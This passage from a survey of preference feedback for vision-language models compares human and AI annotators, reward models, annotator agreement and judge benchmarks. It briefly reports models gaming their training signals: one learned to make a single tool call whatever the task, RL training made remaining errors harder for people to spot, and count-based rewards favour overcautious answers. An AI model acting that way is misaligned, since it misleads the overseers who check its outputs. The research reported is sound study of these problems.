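The last row suggests that the main difficulty is finding the flaws in a response. Once the model has a good critique, turning it into a score is comparatively easy.

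### Training on the pairs

Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to adjust DPO. A pair gets more influence when the reward model sees a large difference between the two responses. If $\delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the strength parameter for the pair is

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

With Zhang and colleagues' settings of $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, a difference of 1 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.12, a difference of 4 gives about 0.14, and no pair can exceed 0.15. At the start of training, each pair's effect on the model is proportional to $\beta$, so the clearest pairs count up to 50% more than the least clear ones. They also set $\beta_0$ as a lower limit, so a pair keeps its normal weight even if the reward model scores it in the opposite order to the human ranking.

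Training three small VLMs this way improved their conversation most. For the largest, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the win rate against other models on the WildVision benchmark rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, rose from 62.3% to 69.3%, while its results on high-resolution photographs fell slightly.

The paper also states that unsafe behavior fell by at least half. Its results support this only for the 7B model, whose average rate of unsafe responses fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The rates for the other two models fell from 65.4% to 47.1% and from 46.6% to 38.9%.

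Hallucination changed much less. The 7B model's average score on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of its answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. The share of detailed descriptions with an invented object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. As with LLaVA-RLHF, the answers scored higher but did not contain many fewer false statements. The annotators' separate scores could have distinguished accuracy from other qualities, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of them.

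### Did the work need people?

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI models cannot replace their human annotators because the models miss fine visual differences and cannot explain their rankings well. In one of their examples, a geometry problem does not give enough information to solve it. GPT-4o, acting as annotator, gave the top rank to a response that worked out an answer anyway, while the human annotator noticed that the problem was unsolvable. This example shows that people can catch flawed questions, but the paper does not report how often they do so or how often GPT-4o fails.

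The test on 170 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks because it treats the human rankings as correct, which favors a reward model trained on rankings from the same annotators. The results by question type also do not fit the argument very well. The paper gives subtle errors in long answers as one of its main reasons for using people, but GPT-4o agreed with the human ranking on 95% of long-answer pairs and 56% of short-answer pairs, its lowest rate.

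On a benchmark from outside the project, the reward model averaged 50.2% and GPT-4o averaged 62.4%, although the paper describes the two as comparable. The gap was widest on questions about hallucination, where the reward model scored 50.5% and GPT-4o scored 67.6%.

Using GPT-4o to expand the reasons complicates the comparison further. The developers prompted it to elaborate on the human comment without speculating, so the verdict still came from the annotator. But the expansion improved the reward model more than the original comments had. The prompt has places for the question, the response and the comment but none for the image, so unless the developers attached the image separately, GPT-4o could not check any visual detail it added.

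Zhang and colleagues' results show that careful human feedback is useful, but they did not directly test whether it is necessary. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same pairs, once with labels from people and once with labels from an AI model.

### How often annotators agree

Neither *RLHF-V* nor *MM-RLHF* reports how often two annotators agreed. Other projects have measured this, and their results suggest that a considerable share of preference labels depends on who provided them.

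*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected 30,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous VLMs on a public website. Three doctoral students, acting as experts, re-judged 100 of the comparisons. They agreed with each other 77% of the time when ties were left out and 59% when ties counted, and with the original voters 72% and 56% of the time. The public's votes were therefore nearly as consistent as the experts' judgments, but the experts often disagreed with each other.

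Clearer instructions help annotators agree. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge long responses, with three experts for each response. In early trials, all three agreed on whether a response was correct 61% of the time. The researchers then told them to count major omissions as errors and to ignore doubtful points, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimous agreement rose to 75%. Part of the improvement presumably came from removing hard questions from the task, which makes the labels more consistent but leaves those questions unanswered.

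Two smaller measurements of agreement are in a similar range. In *LPOI* (2025), crowdworkers chose the more accurate of two responses for 80 image questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect. *InterMT* (2025) reports raw agreement of 81% to 86% on conversations that mix images and text. According to the text, written feedback raised agreement by 5 to 10 points, but the figures listed in the paper show gains of about 2 to 5.

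Agreement between annotators also depends on the kind of response. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three annotators mark the hallucinated words in each of 20,000 responses. Annotators agreed most on errors that people had written deliberately and least on randomly chosen model outputs, which are the closest to what annotators judge in preference training.

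One of their examples shows why corrections can also be ambiguous. A VLM stated that a black sheep was grazing and cited its lowered head as evidence. All three annotators classed this as an invention, but one marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer passages, and the third marked the whole response. If they had been correcting the response, they might have produced three different preference pairs.

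### Errors that people miss

Disagreement is at least visible in the data. When every annotator overlooks the same error, the label looks reliable and is wrong.

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, asked 40 volunteers to find the one wrong word in short image descriptions, with a limit of 15 seconds each. Everyone noticed when a cloudy sky was called "cloudless". Only one in five noticed when a boat was wrongly described as wooden, and half of the responses to that item came within 2.3 seconds. The researchers classed 351 errors as obvious and 219 as elusive. An error counted as elusive if at most two of five people found it, or if three found it but slowly. The elusive errors mostly concerned small attributes, materials and the relations between nearby objects. Paid annotators with several minutes per response would surely catch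 more of them, but they also have far more text to check.

Training can make the problem worse. A follow-up paper, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trained a VLM with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its remaining errors were harder to spot. Ten people detected 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's.

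The researchers then changed the reward to penalize wrong answers more heavily on questions that people tended to misjudge. An error that 20% of people caught received four times the penalty weight of one that 80% caught. Detection rose to 77.2%, and the model also became more accurate on the elusive errors. The human test used only 100 false statements per model, and the reward came from reference answers, not from human preferences. If preference training has the same effect, annotators will find it harder to correct a model as it improves.

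### Length, confidence and caution

Annotators also respond to style. Chou and colleagues estimated how much by adding response length to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, the probability that a user prefers model $a$ to model $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(s_a - s_b + \gamma d)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is the normalized difference in length between their responses, and $\gamma$ is the influence of length. Length had more influence than any other style feature tested, with a $\gamma$ of 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework questions and 0.46 for image descriptions. If two models were equally strong, a $d$ of 1 would raise the longer image description's chance of winning from 50% to 61%. Some of this effect may be legitimate, because a longer description can be more complete. But length mattered most for image descriptions, where users had the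 least help from a known right answer.

There is less evidence about how a confident tone affects annotators. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* cites research on text models in which explanations helped people check claims faster but misled them when the explanations were wrong. A confident tone probably also sways people who compare descriptions of images, but none of these preference datasets includes a measurement of the effect.

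Models trained on feedback from equally careful annotators could end up with opposite habits if the annotators' instructions differ. Mickus and colleagues told annotators not to mark hedged wording such as "it looks like" as a hallucination, because they consider it good for a model to express uncertainty. Their data are for testing hallucination detectors, but in preference training the same rule would let a model avoid penalties by hedging everything. The MM-RLHF guidelines instead give the highest rating for visual faithfulness to precise responses that include "useful additional details".

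Developers can also influence annotators by having reward models rank the responses in advance as a guide, as they did for Seed1.5-VL. This saves time, but annotators may follow the suggested ranking when they are unsure, and their labels then partly repeat the reward model's judgment.

### Whose preferences?

The people who provide feedback are rarely representative of users. The crowdworkers in *LPOI* came from English-speaking countries, and Mickus and colleagues employed mostly European university students as annotators. Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and questions in their data that most of their voters live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in science or technology.

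Annotators' backgrounds can strongly affect their judgments of taste. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed 626 images of food, clothing and buildings to five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China. The annotators rated qualities that the two cultures might judge differently, such as how appealing a convenience-store meal is. Ratings were consistent within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. Both groups correctly recognized which culture an image came from, so their disagreement was about its merits.

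These ten people cannot represent two countries, and the researchers used AI-generated images and deliberately included items likely to divide the groups. *Multi3Hate* (2024) offers some support from a different task, in which annotators' cultural background significantly affected whether they labeled a meme as hate speech. Neither study examined the preference data that developers use to train VLMs. There is still little direct evidence of cultural or demographic bias in those data. Such bias would probably matter less for counting chairs than for judging whether a description of a person or a meal is appropriate.

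## How do vision-language models supply the feedback instead?

An AI annotator is a VLM that takes an image, a question and one or more responses and returns scores or a preference, as a human annotator would. The main attraction is cost. People needed several minutes to annotate a question with long answers for MM-RLHF, while GPT-4V could rate four responses to a question for less than half a cent. The training methods are the same as for human feedback. AI feedback designs differ mainly in how difficult a judgment they require from the VLM.

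### A stronger model rates whole responses

Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *SILKIE*, built VLFeedback, the first large preference dataset for VLMs with labels from a model. It began with 80,258 instructions. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, raised the number to 82,385, mainly by adding 2,127 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. They made the preference pairs in four steps:

1. They took instructions from existing datasets. Most were general questions about images, but some concerned documents or medical scans, and others contained misleading assumptions.
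2. For each instruction, four models picked at random from a pool of 12 wrote a response. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4V itself.
3. GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and all four responses. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave its reasons.
4. They averaged the three ratings. Of any two responses to the same instruction, the one with the higher average became the chosen response. They discarded ties.

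Four responses yield up to six pairs, and the larger dataset contains about 399,000 pairs. Each instruction cost about 0.4 cents to annotate, while LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons cost about 30 cents each.

Averaging treats the criteria as interchangeable. Suppose one response gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness, another gets 3 and 5, and both get the same ethics rating. Their averages tie, so the pair drops out of the data even though the first response is clearly less accurate. LLaVA-RLHF's form, which put hallucinations first, would have recorded a preference.

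In the first version, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 83.1% of 100 pairs. On a later sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with them 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. On the unsafe prompts, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Some disagreements were clear visual errors by GPT-4V. In one case, it denied that there was a white-framed clock on a wall, although all the human annotators saw it, and so marked the correct answer as the worse one.

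### What the ratings achieved

Li and colleagues used DPO on these pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7B model, and named the result Silkie. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, its perception score rose from 1,439 to 1,540 and its score on reasoning tasks from 363 to 397. It also improved on MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions (45.7 to 49.9), and on MMMU, a set of exam questions from many subjects (35.9 to 37.4). Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, but that score also rewards informative answers, and Silkie's answers grew from 22 to 27 words on average, so the gain may not mean that it hallucinated less.

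Li and colleagues tested whether the ratings mattered by replacing them with simple rules. Always choosing the longest response lowered the MME perception score to 1,334, and always choosing GPT-4V's own response lowered it to 1,210. The ratings therefore contained information beyond a response's length and which model wrote it.

In another control, ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4V's responses, without preferences, raised the perception score to 1,583 and the MM-Vet score to 50.7, both higher than Silkie's. But it lowered the scores on MMMU and on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, while Silkie improved on both. Some of Silkie's gains may therefore come from exposure to a better model's answers, and the preferences may help mainly with reasoning.

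The amount and mix of data also mattered. Training on less than a fifth of the pairs hardly changed performance. Training on the full dataset did little for safety, because only a small share of its prompts were unsafe. Training a separate model on only the unsafe prompts raised the average score on RTVLM, a safety benchmark, from 5.71 to 7.19.

### A model checks one claim at a time

GPT-4V was proprietary and far stronger than the model it was helping to train. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used open models as annotators instead, and made the judgment easier so that these models could do it. In their main experiment the policy was LLaVA-1.5-7B and the annotator was the 34B version of LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model from the same family.

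The policy first answers the same prompt several times, each time with a different random seed. Because the responses come from one model under the same settings, they share a style, and their differences have more to do with content.

A small language model then splits each response into separate factual claims, leaves out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. LLaVA-NeXT answers one question at a time while looking at the image. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. The score of a response is

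$$S = -n_{\text{rej}}$$

where $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims.

Suppose the policy describes a kitchen like this: "A kettle stands on the stove next to a bowl of oranges. The wall clock reads 11:20. It is a cozy room." The last sentence is an opinion and drops out. With invented probabilities, the rest might go as follows:

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Result |
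|---|---|---|---|
| Does a kettle stand on the stove? | 0.95 | 0.04 | accepted |
| Is there a bowl of oranges next to the kettle? | 0.22 | 0.75 | rejected |
| Does the wall clock read 11:20? | 0.47 | 0.51 | rejected |

The response scores −2. If another response mentions the kettle, a wall clock and a red towel, and the annotator accepts all three claims, it scores 0 and becomes the chosen response. The annotator only narrowly rejected the first response's claim about the clock, but that rejection counts as much as the confident one. Two responses with equal scores do not form a pair.

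Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each response by the share of its claims that the annotator rejected. This worked less well. People agreed with 83.3% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% when the score was the number of rejected claims. This is probably because padding a response with correct claims lowers the share without removing any errors. For example, two errors are 50% of four claims but 20% of ten.

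A plain count of errors instead favors short responses, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore removed pairs with very short chosen responses until the average difference in length was less than one word. They also kept at most two pairs per instruction.

The procedure ran four times, with 4,000 instructions in each round. After each round of DPO, the updated policy generated the next set of responses, so the preference pairs reflected its current mistakes. Collecting the feedback took 48 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and training took six hours.

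### How much the splitting helped

Yu and colleagues compared several ways of labeling pairs by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same amount of data from each:

| Source of the preferences | Pairs people agreed with | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT rates whole responses | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT checks separate claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |
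| OmniLMM, a 12B model, checks separate claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

With the same annotator, splitting raised human agreement from 66.7% to 96.7%. Training on the whole-response ratings achieved almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues measured agreement more loosely than VLFeedback did. They counted a pair as correct if people found the chosen response at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted as agreement. This probably explains much of the gap between the 92.3% for GPT-4V's ratings here and the 76% that Li and colleagues measured. The sample may also have been small, since 66.7%, 90.0% and 96.7% match 20, 27 and 29 pairs out of 30. The hallucination rates are stronger evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

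After all four rounds, the share of descriptions with an invented object had fallen from 54.5% to 10.5%, below the annotator's own 12.6%. People also marked errors of every kind in 146 responses, where the share with at least one error fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Yu and colleagues also obtained a large reduction in a 12B model that labeled its own responses.

The trained 7B model can also rank its own answers. DPO implies a reward for each response, and Yu and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens $T$ to avoid favoring short ones:

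$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, x)}$$

Choosing the best of 32 answers by this score lowered the object figure from 10.5% to 6.8%.

### Why the policy should write both responses

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of responses to the instructions from RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections. When the model wrote both responses in each pair, 10.1% of its descriptions contained an invented object after training. When they replaced the chosen responses with ones corrected by human annotators, 25.7% did.

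Yu and colleagues present this as the benefit of sampling both responses from the same model, but the comparison changed the author of the chosen response as well as its source. They noted that the human versions were more accurate, so the result shows most clearly that better text can make worse training data. They suspected that a mix of authors lets the model learn superficial differences in style. The policy would also seldom have written the human versions itself, and DPO has trouble making such responses likely.

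The model's low hallucination rate came with lower scores on some general benchmarks. Yu and colleagues reported no loss of general ability, citing a rise from 33.3 to 35.4 on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the 7B model more widely and found that it scored below LLaVA-1.5-7B on both MME perception (1,363 compared with 1,511) and MM-Vet (26.7 compared with 31.1). A score that only counts rejected claims does not reward useful content, so a model can do well by being cautious.

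### Errors planted in good answers

POVID avoids the need for a judge. It starts with a response presumed to be accurate and has a model rewrite it to include false details. The original becomes the chosen response and the altered version the rejected one. These labels are correct as long as the original is accurate and the added details are false.

Related methods create the pair of better and worse responses in different ways. In HA-DPO, GPT-4 finds and corrects errors in an existing description, and the corrected version is the better one. BPO creates the worse response, either by distorting the image the model sees or by having a text-only model insert errors.

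Training on planted errors, as POVID does, helps a model more with yes/no questions than with its own writing. In tests by Yu and colleagues, POVID raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 73.5% to 82.9%, compared with 76.8% for RLAIF-V. But the share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 54.5% to 48.1%, and the share of responses with any error stayed at about 67%. HA-DPO, which corrects errors that a model actually made, lowered these shares to 39.9% and 53.4%.

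The difference makes sense if the policy would not have made the planted errors itself. Learning to reject "a bowl of oranges" helps with a question about oranges, but it does little for a model that tends to hallucinate lamps. Li and colleagues also found that POVID lowered the MME perception score from 1,511 to 1,424 and the MMMU score from 35.3 to 34.0. The editing traces that Seed1.5-VL's developers warned about are a further risk.

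### Models trained to judge

General-purpose VLMs are often poor judges without extra training. Xiong and colleagues observed that LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, tended to repeat the same verdict, such as a tie or a score of 6. A proprietary judge works better, but every use costs money. They estimated that three rounds of preference training with GPT-4o as the judge cost about $690. They therefore trained LLaVA-OneVision as a judge and named the resulting model LLaVA-Critic.

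LLaVA-Critic was trained on 113,000 judgments, some of which rely on human preferences. In about 73,000 of them, GPT-4o scored a single response and explained the score. The other 40,000 compare two responses. About 25,000 of these comparisons took their preferences from VLFeedback, and about 15,000 took them from the human annotators of LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. GPT-4o wrote the reasons for both groups.

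Xiong and colleagues took 2,000 comparisons that members of the public had voted on, left out the ties, and measured how often the judge agreed with the voters. Training raised the 7B model's agreement from 64.0% to 72.2%. The 72B version reached 73.6%, about the same as GPT-4o's 73.4%.

To produce preference pairs, the policy writes five responses to each question, and LLaVA-Critic compares every two of them in both orders. If $a_{ij}$ is the score it gives response $j$ relative to response $i$, the total for response $i$ is

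$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The first sum covers the comparisons in which response $i$ comes second, and the second sum covers those in which it comes first. If the judge gives a constant bonus to whichever response comes second, the bonus appears equally often in both sums and cancels. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form the pair for DPO.

### Adding an object detector

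A judge that learns only from other VLMs can inherit their mistakes. *VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds separate visual evidence from an object detector, a program that locates and names the objects in an image.

The researchers began with images and questions that already had good answers and had a weak VLM write additional ones. Any additional answer that mentioned an object not found by an object detector became a rejected response. A stronger VLM examined the remaining answers using the detector's list of objects. When it judged a supposedly bad answer to be correct, the researchers replaced that answer with a deliberately wrong version of the good answer, made by changing two of its objects.

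Next, a strong VLM wrote a critique of each response, focusing on missing key objects and serious errors. The reward model, VL-GenRM, learned to write such a critique and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether the response is correct. The probability of "yes" is the score. In later rounds, VL-GenRM wrote its own critiques, and the researchers kept those that separated the good response from the bad one by a suitable margin.

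The detector improved accuracy on VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better response in each of 1,250 pairs. A 7B Qwen model was right 61.8% of the time when trained on unchecked pairs and 67.3% when trained on checked pairs. Critiques raised the figure to 70.9%. Explanations that described the image instead of criticizing the response lowered it to 57.0%, probably because the descriptions also contained hallucinations.

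The finished judge scored 72.3% overall. Training raised the Qwen model's accuracy as a judge on hallucination questions from 53.6% to 82.4%, but lowered it on reasoning questions from 69.8% to 58.8%. An object detector can help check whether an object is in a picture, but it is little help in checking reasoning such as a geometry proof.

The hallucination result also benefits from a close match between the training and test data. VL-RewardBench takes its hallucination questions from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, so some of the rejected responses contain planted errors like the ones VL-GenRM learned from. Zhang, Miao and colleagues checked for contamination and concluded that the similarity did not account for the whole gain. In a more practical test, VL-GenRM chose the best of 16 answers from three other VLMs, which raised those models' benchmark scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

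### Reward models inside reinforcement learning

More recent projects use judges in reinforcement learning to score each new response from the policy. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a reward model and tests it by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO. The training uses questions with known answers to compare three rewards: 1 or 0 for an exact match, the reward model's score, and a combination of the two.

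*V-Rubrics* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-235B to judge the responses of an 8B model from the same family. Each of the 50,248 training examples comes with a reference answer and a rubric, a list of specific points to check, including visual faithfulness. Like RLAIF-V, this breaks a hard judgment into small ones. But RLAIF-V takes its claims from the response, so it can't detect omissions. A rubric can list things that a good answer should mention because it exists before the response.

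### Are human labels better than AI labels?

Two published comparisons of AI and human feedback measured different things, and their results appear to contradict each other. Li and colleagues report broader improvements from AI labels than from human ones, while Zhang and colleagues, who created MM-RLHF, state that even GPT-4o does much worse than human experts at comparing responses.

Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections and another on AI-labeled pairs for 1,400 prompts from VLFeedback. The AI-labeled pairs improved results on MME perception and MM-Vet and left MMHal-Bench results about the same. The human corrections improved MMHal-Bench results but lowered the MM-Vet and MME reasoning scores.

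However, RLHF-V deals only with hallucination, while VLFeedback covers many tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute the result to RLHF-V's narrow scope. The two responses in an RLHF-V pair also differ by only a few edited words, while the VLFeedback pairs in this experiment set the best response to a prompt against the worst. The experiment compares two datasets, so it is no evidence that GPT-4V's individual judgments were better than a person's.

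GPT-4o agreed with the human rankings in MM-RLHF 74% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4V's 76% in VLFeedback. The two papers reached opposite conclusions because they judged these figures by different standards. Li and colleagues compared the 76% with the rate at which people agreed with each other and found no gap. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, treating the human ranking as correct and counting every disagreement as a mistake by GPT-4o.

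The pairs probably also differed in difficulty. MM-RLHF's responses came from strong models, whose answers can be hard to tell apart. VLFeedback's pool included a model whose average rating for visual faithfulness was 1.5 out of 5, and its responses would have been easy to reject.

Another explanation for RLAIF-V's large advantage over human corrections is that LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model being trained, had written none of the responses that RLHF-V's annotators corrected. On the same instructions, training on RLHF-V's pairs left 28.5% of the model's descriptions with an invented object, compared with 10.1% for RLAIF-V. Most of the corrected responses came from Muffin and the original LLaVA, and Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the kinds of questions on which those models hallucinated and the kinds on which LLaVA-1.5 did. AI annotators have a real advantage because they can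 label fresh responses from every new model at little cost, but people labeling the same fresh responses might have done as well or better.

Xiong and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They gave the same starting model the same questions and the same DPO procedure and changed only the judge. One of the judges was LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which had learned from human comparisons:

| Policy | Judge | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision | MMHal-Bench |
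|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No preference training | 90.7 | 54.0 | 3.19 |
| 7B | The 7B model, untrained as a judge | 98.6 | 66.6 | 3.79 |
| 7B | Human-trained reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 4.01 |
| 7B | LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 67.3 | 3.91 |
| 72B | No preference training | 93.5 | 51.7 | 3.61 |
| 72B | Human-trained reward model | 103.2 | 65.2 | 3.67 |
| 72B | LLaVA-Critic | 104.4 | 70.0 | 3.77 |

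LLaVA-Critic scored higher in every comparison except MMHal-Bench at 7B, where the human-trained model led by 0.1 points. Most of the improvement at 7B appeared with every judge, including the untrained one.

LLaVA-Critic had two advantages in this comparison. It was trained on about ten times as many judgments as the older reward model, including most of the same human comparisons. It was also trained to imitate GPT-4o's scores using the grading instructions from these three benchmarks, which are themselves graded by GPT models. Its training images did not overlap with the tests, but it still steered the policy toward answers that this kind of grader scores highly.

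These experiments support a practical case for AI labels more than a claim that they are more accurate than human labels. Models can label far more data than people can, cover more tasks and keep up with the policy as it changes. Like MM-RLHF, the experiments don't include a direct test in which people and a model label the same pairs.

### What developers disclose

Developers of widely used VLMs usually combine several kinds of feedback. According to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Seed1.5-VL is trained with both RLHF and rewards from programs that verify answers, and MiMo-VL is trained with several kinds of reward on responses it has just generated.

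The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes AI feedback at several stages. Before supervised fine-tuning, reward models built from Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, scored demonstrations for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. For questions about images, the scoring emphasized whether a response used the visual information correctly. The Qwen Team removed the low-scoring demonstrations.

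During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the text-only Qwen3 judge open-ended responses by comparing them with reference answers. A model judge can accept a correct answer in unusual wording that a strict rule would reject. The judge can be a text-only model because it can compare the response with the reference without seeing the image. Like the captions in LLaVA-RLHF, the reference doesn't help with details it omits.

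The Qwen Team also trained the model to use tools, such as zooming in on part of an image. Qwen3-32B judged whether the final answer was correct, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged whether the reasoning made proper use of the tool's output. In early runs, the model learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required, so the team added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target set by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The stated aims of this training include matching human preferences, but the rewards the report describes come from rules and the company's own models.

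## How accurate and how biased are AI annotators?

AI annotators make both random and systematic errors. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal, but the policy can learn a systematic one, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. To measure accuracy, researchers compare the annotator's choices with people's choices between the same responses. To measure bias, they change one thing about the input, such as the order of the responses, and record whether the annotator's choice changes.

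### Two benchmarks for judges

VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench are widely used to test the accuracy of AI judges. Each item has an image, a question and two responses. A judge's score is how often it picks the response that people marked as better, so random guessing would give about 50%.

To collect hard cases for *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had four small VLMs judge pairs from existing preference datasets, three times each and in random order. They kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong, then checked the labels by hand and discarded three quarters of those pairs, which left 183 on general questions and 749 on hallucination. For another 318 pairs, on reasoning, strong models answered exam and math questions, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people corrected them.

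A score of 65% on VL-RewardBench doesn't mean that a third of a judge's labels are wrong in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists of pairs that similar models misjudge. For the same reason, LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose correctly on only 20.1% of the hallucination pairs, far below chance. On randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%.

The selection also weakens Li, Wei and colleagues' conclusion that judges fail more at perception than at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. But the reasoning pairs never went through the small-model filter, so they were probably easier.

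Yasunaga and colleagues' Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs of responses covering long answers, college-level knowledge, math, coding, safety and short visual questions. For knowledge and math questions, one model wrote both responses, which limits differences in style. Experts removed 40% of the samples because the final answer was correct but the reasoning was faulty. About half of the safety pairs concern social bias. A typical question is whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the correct response is "unclear". The others are about whether a meme is mean. The memes' license prevented their release, so only 4,711 pairs are available to other researchers.

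### Scores by category

The best judges of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored 67.2% and 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, and both scored about 72% on Multimodal RewardBench. Specialized reward models have since scored higher. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.2% and 85.6% on the same benchmarks for Proxy-GRM, a 7B model that writes a rubric, applies it to both responses and gives a verdict. In training, the model received one point for a correct verdict and another if a separate model, given the rubric, also picked the right response.

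*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, which scores 21 qualities, such as object counting or geometry, and combines the three most relevant to the question. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses no human preference labels. Li, Fan and colleagues left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained one small linear layer on its internal states to score web captions higher than altered copies, in which, for example, a red fence becomes blue.

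The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three rows come from VL-RewardBench and the rest from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Category | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MM-RLHF-Reward | VL-MDR | Linear layer on Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 49.1 | 68.1 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 47.5 |
| Hallucination | 67.6 | 70.7 | 50.5 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| Reasoning | 70.5 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 66.3 |
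| Correctness of long answers | 62.6 | 58.4 | 61.7 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Preference between long answers | 69.0 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 63.6 |
| Knowledge | 72.0 | 78.1 | 54.3 | 67.8 | 64.3 |
| Math | 67.6 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 73.9 |
| Coding | 62.1 | 71.3 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 56.7 |
| Social bias | 74.8 | 72.0 | 92.9 | 51.2 | 74.2 |
| Short visual questions | 87.2 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 91.1 |

None of these judges is reliable in every category. VL-MDR has the best math score but falls below chance on coding, while the linear layer scores highest on hallucination but slightly below chance on general questions. The comparison doesn't include the frontier VLMs of 2026, which may well judge better.

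High scores on hallucination should be treated with some caution. Proxy-GRM and VL-MDR were trained on RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, two of the three datasets that supplied the hallucination pairs, so they had seen similar errors in training even if no pair was repeated. The linear layer did not have that advantage, although its altered captions resemble the errors planted in POVID, the third dataset.

MM-RLHF-Reward, the critique-writing model built by Zhang and colleagues, is the clearest example of a model whose score depends on the benchmark. It scores 82.3% on its developers' own test, close to VL-MDR's 85.3%, the best result that Chen, Huang and colleagues list. On VL-RewardBench it scores 50.2%, no better than chance. The developers' test uses rankings from the same annotators as the training data, so the model may have learned those annotators' preferences for that set of responses rather than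 how to check images in general.

### Position and length

A judge has position bias if the order of the responses in the prompt affects its verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested five VLMs on the same pairs of responses in both orders. Some models chose the same response both times much more consistently than others.

Both benchmarks shuffle the order of responses, which keeps position bias from helping or hurting a judge's overall score but does not correct individual labels. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 20% of pairs and is right 80% of the time in the rest. With random order, 26% of its labels are wrong, 10% because of position and 16% for other reasons. If developers instead run both orders and discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, the position errors disappear and 20% of the remaining labels are wrong.

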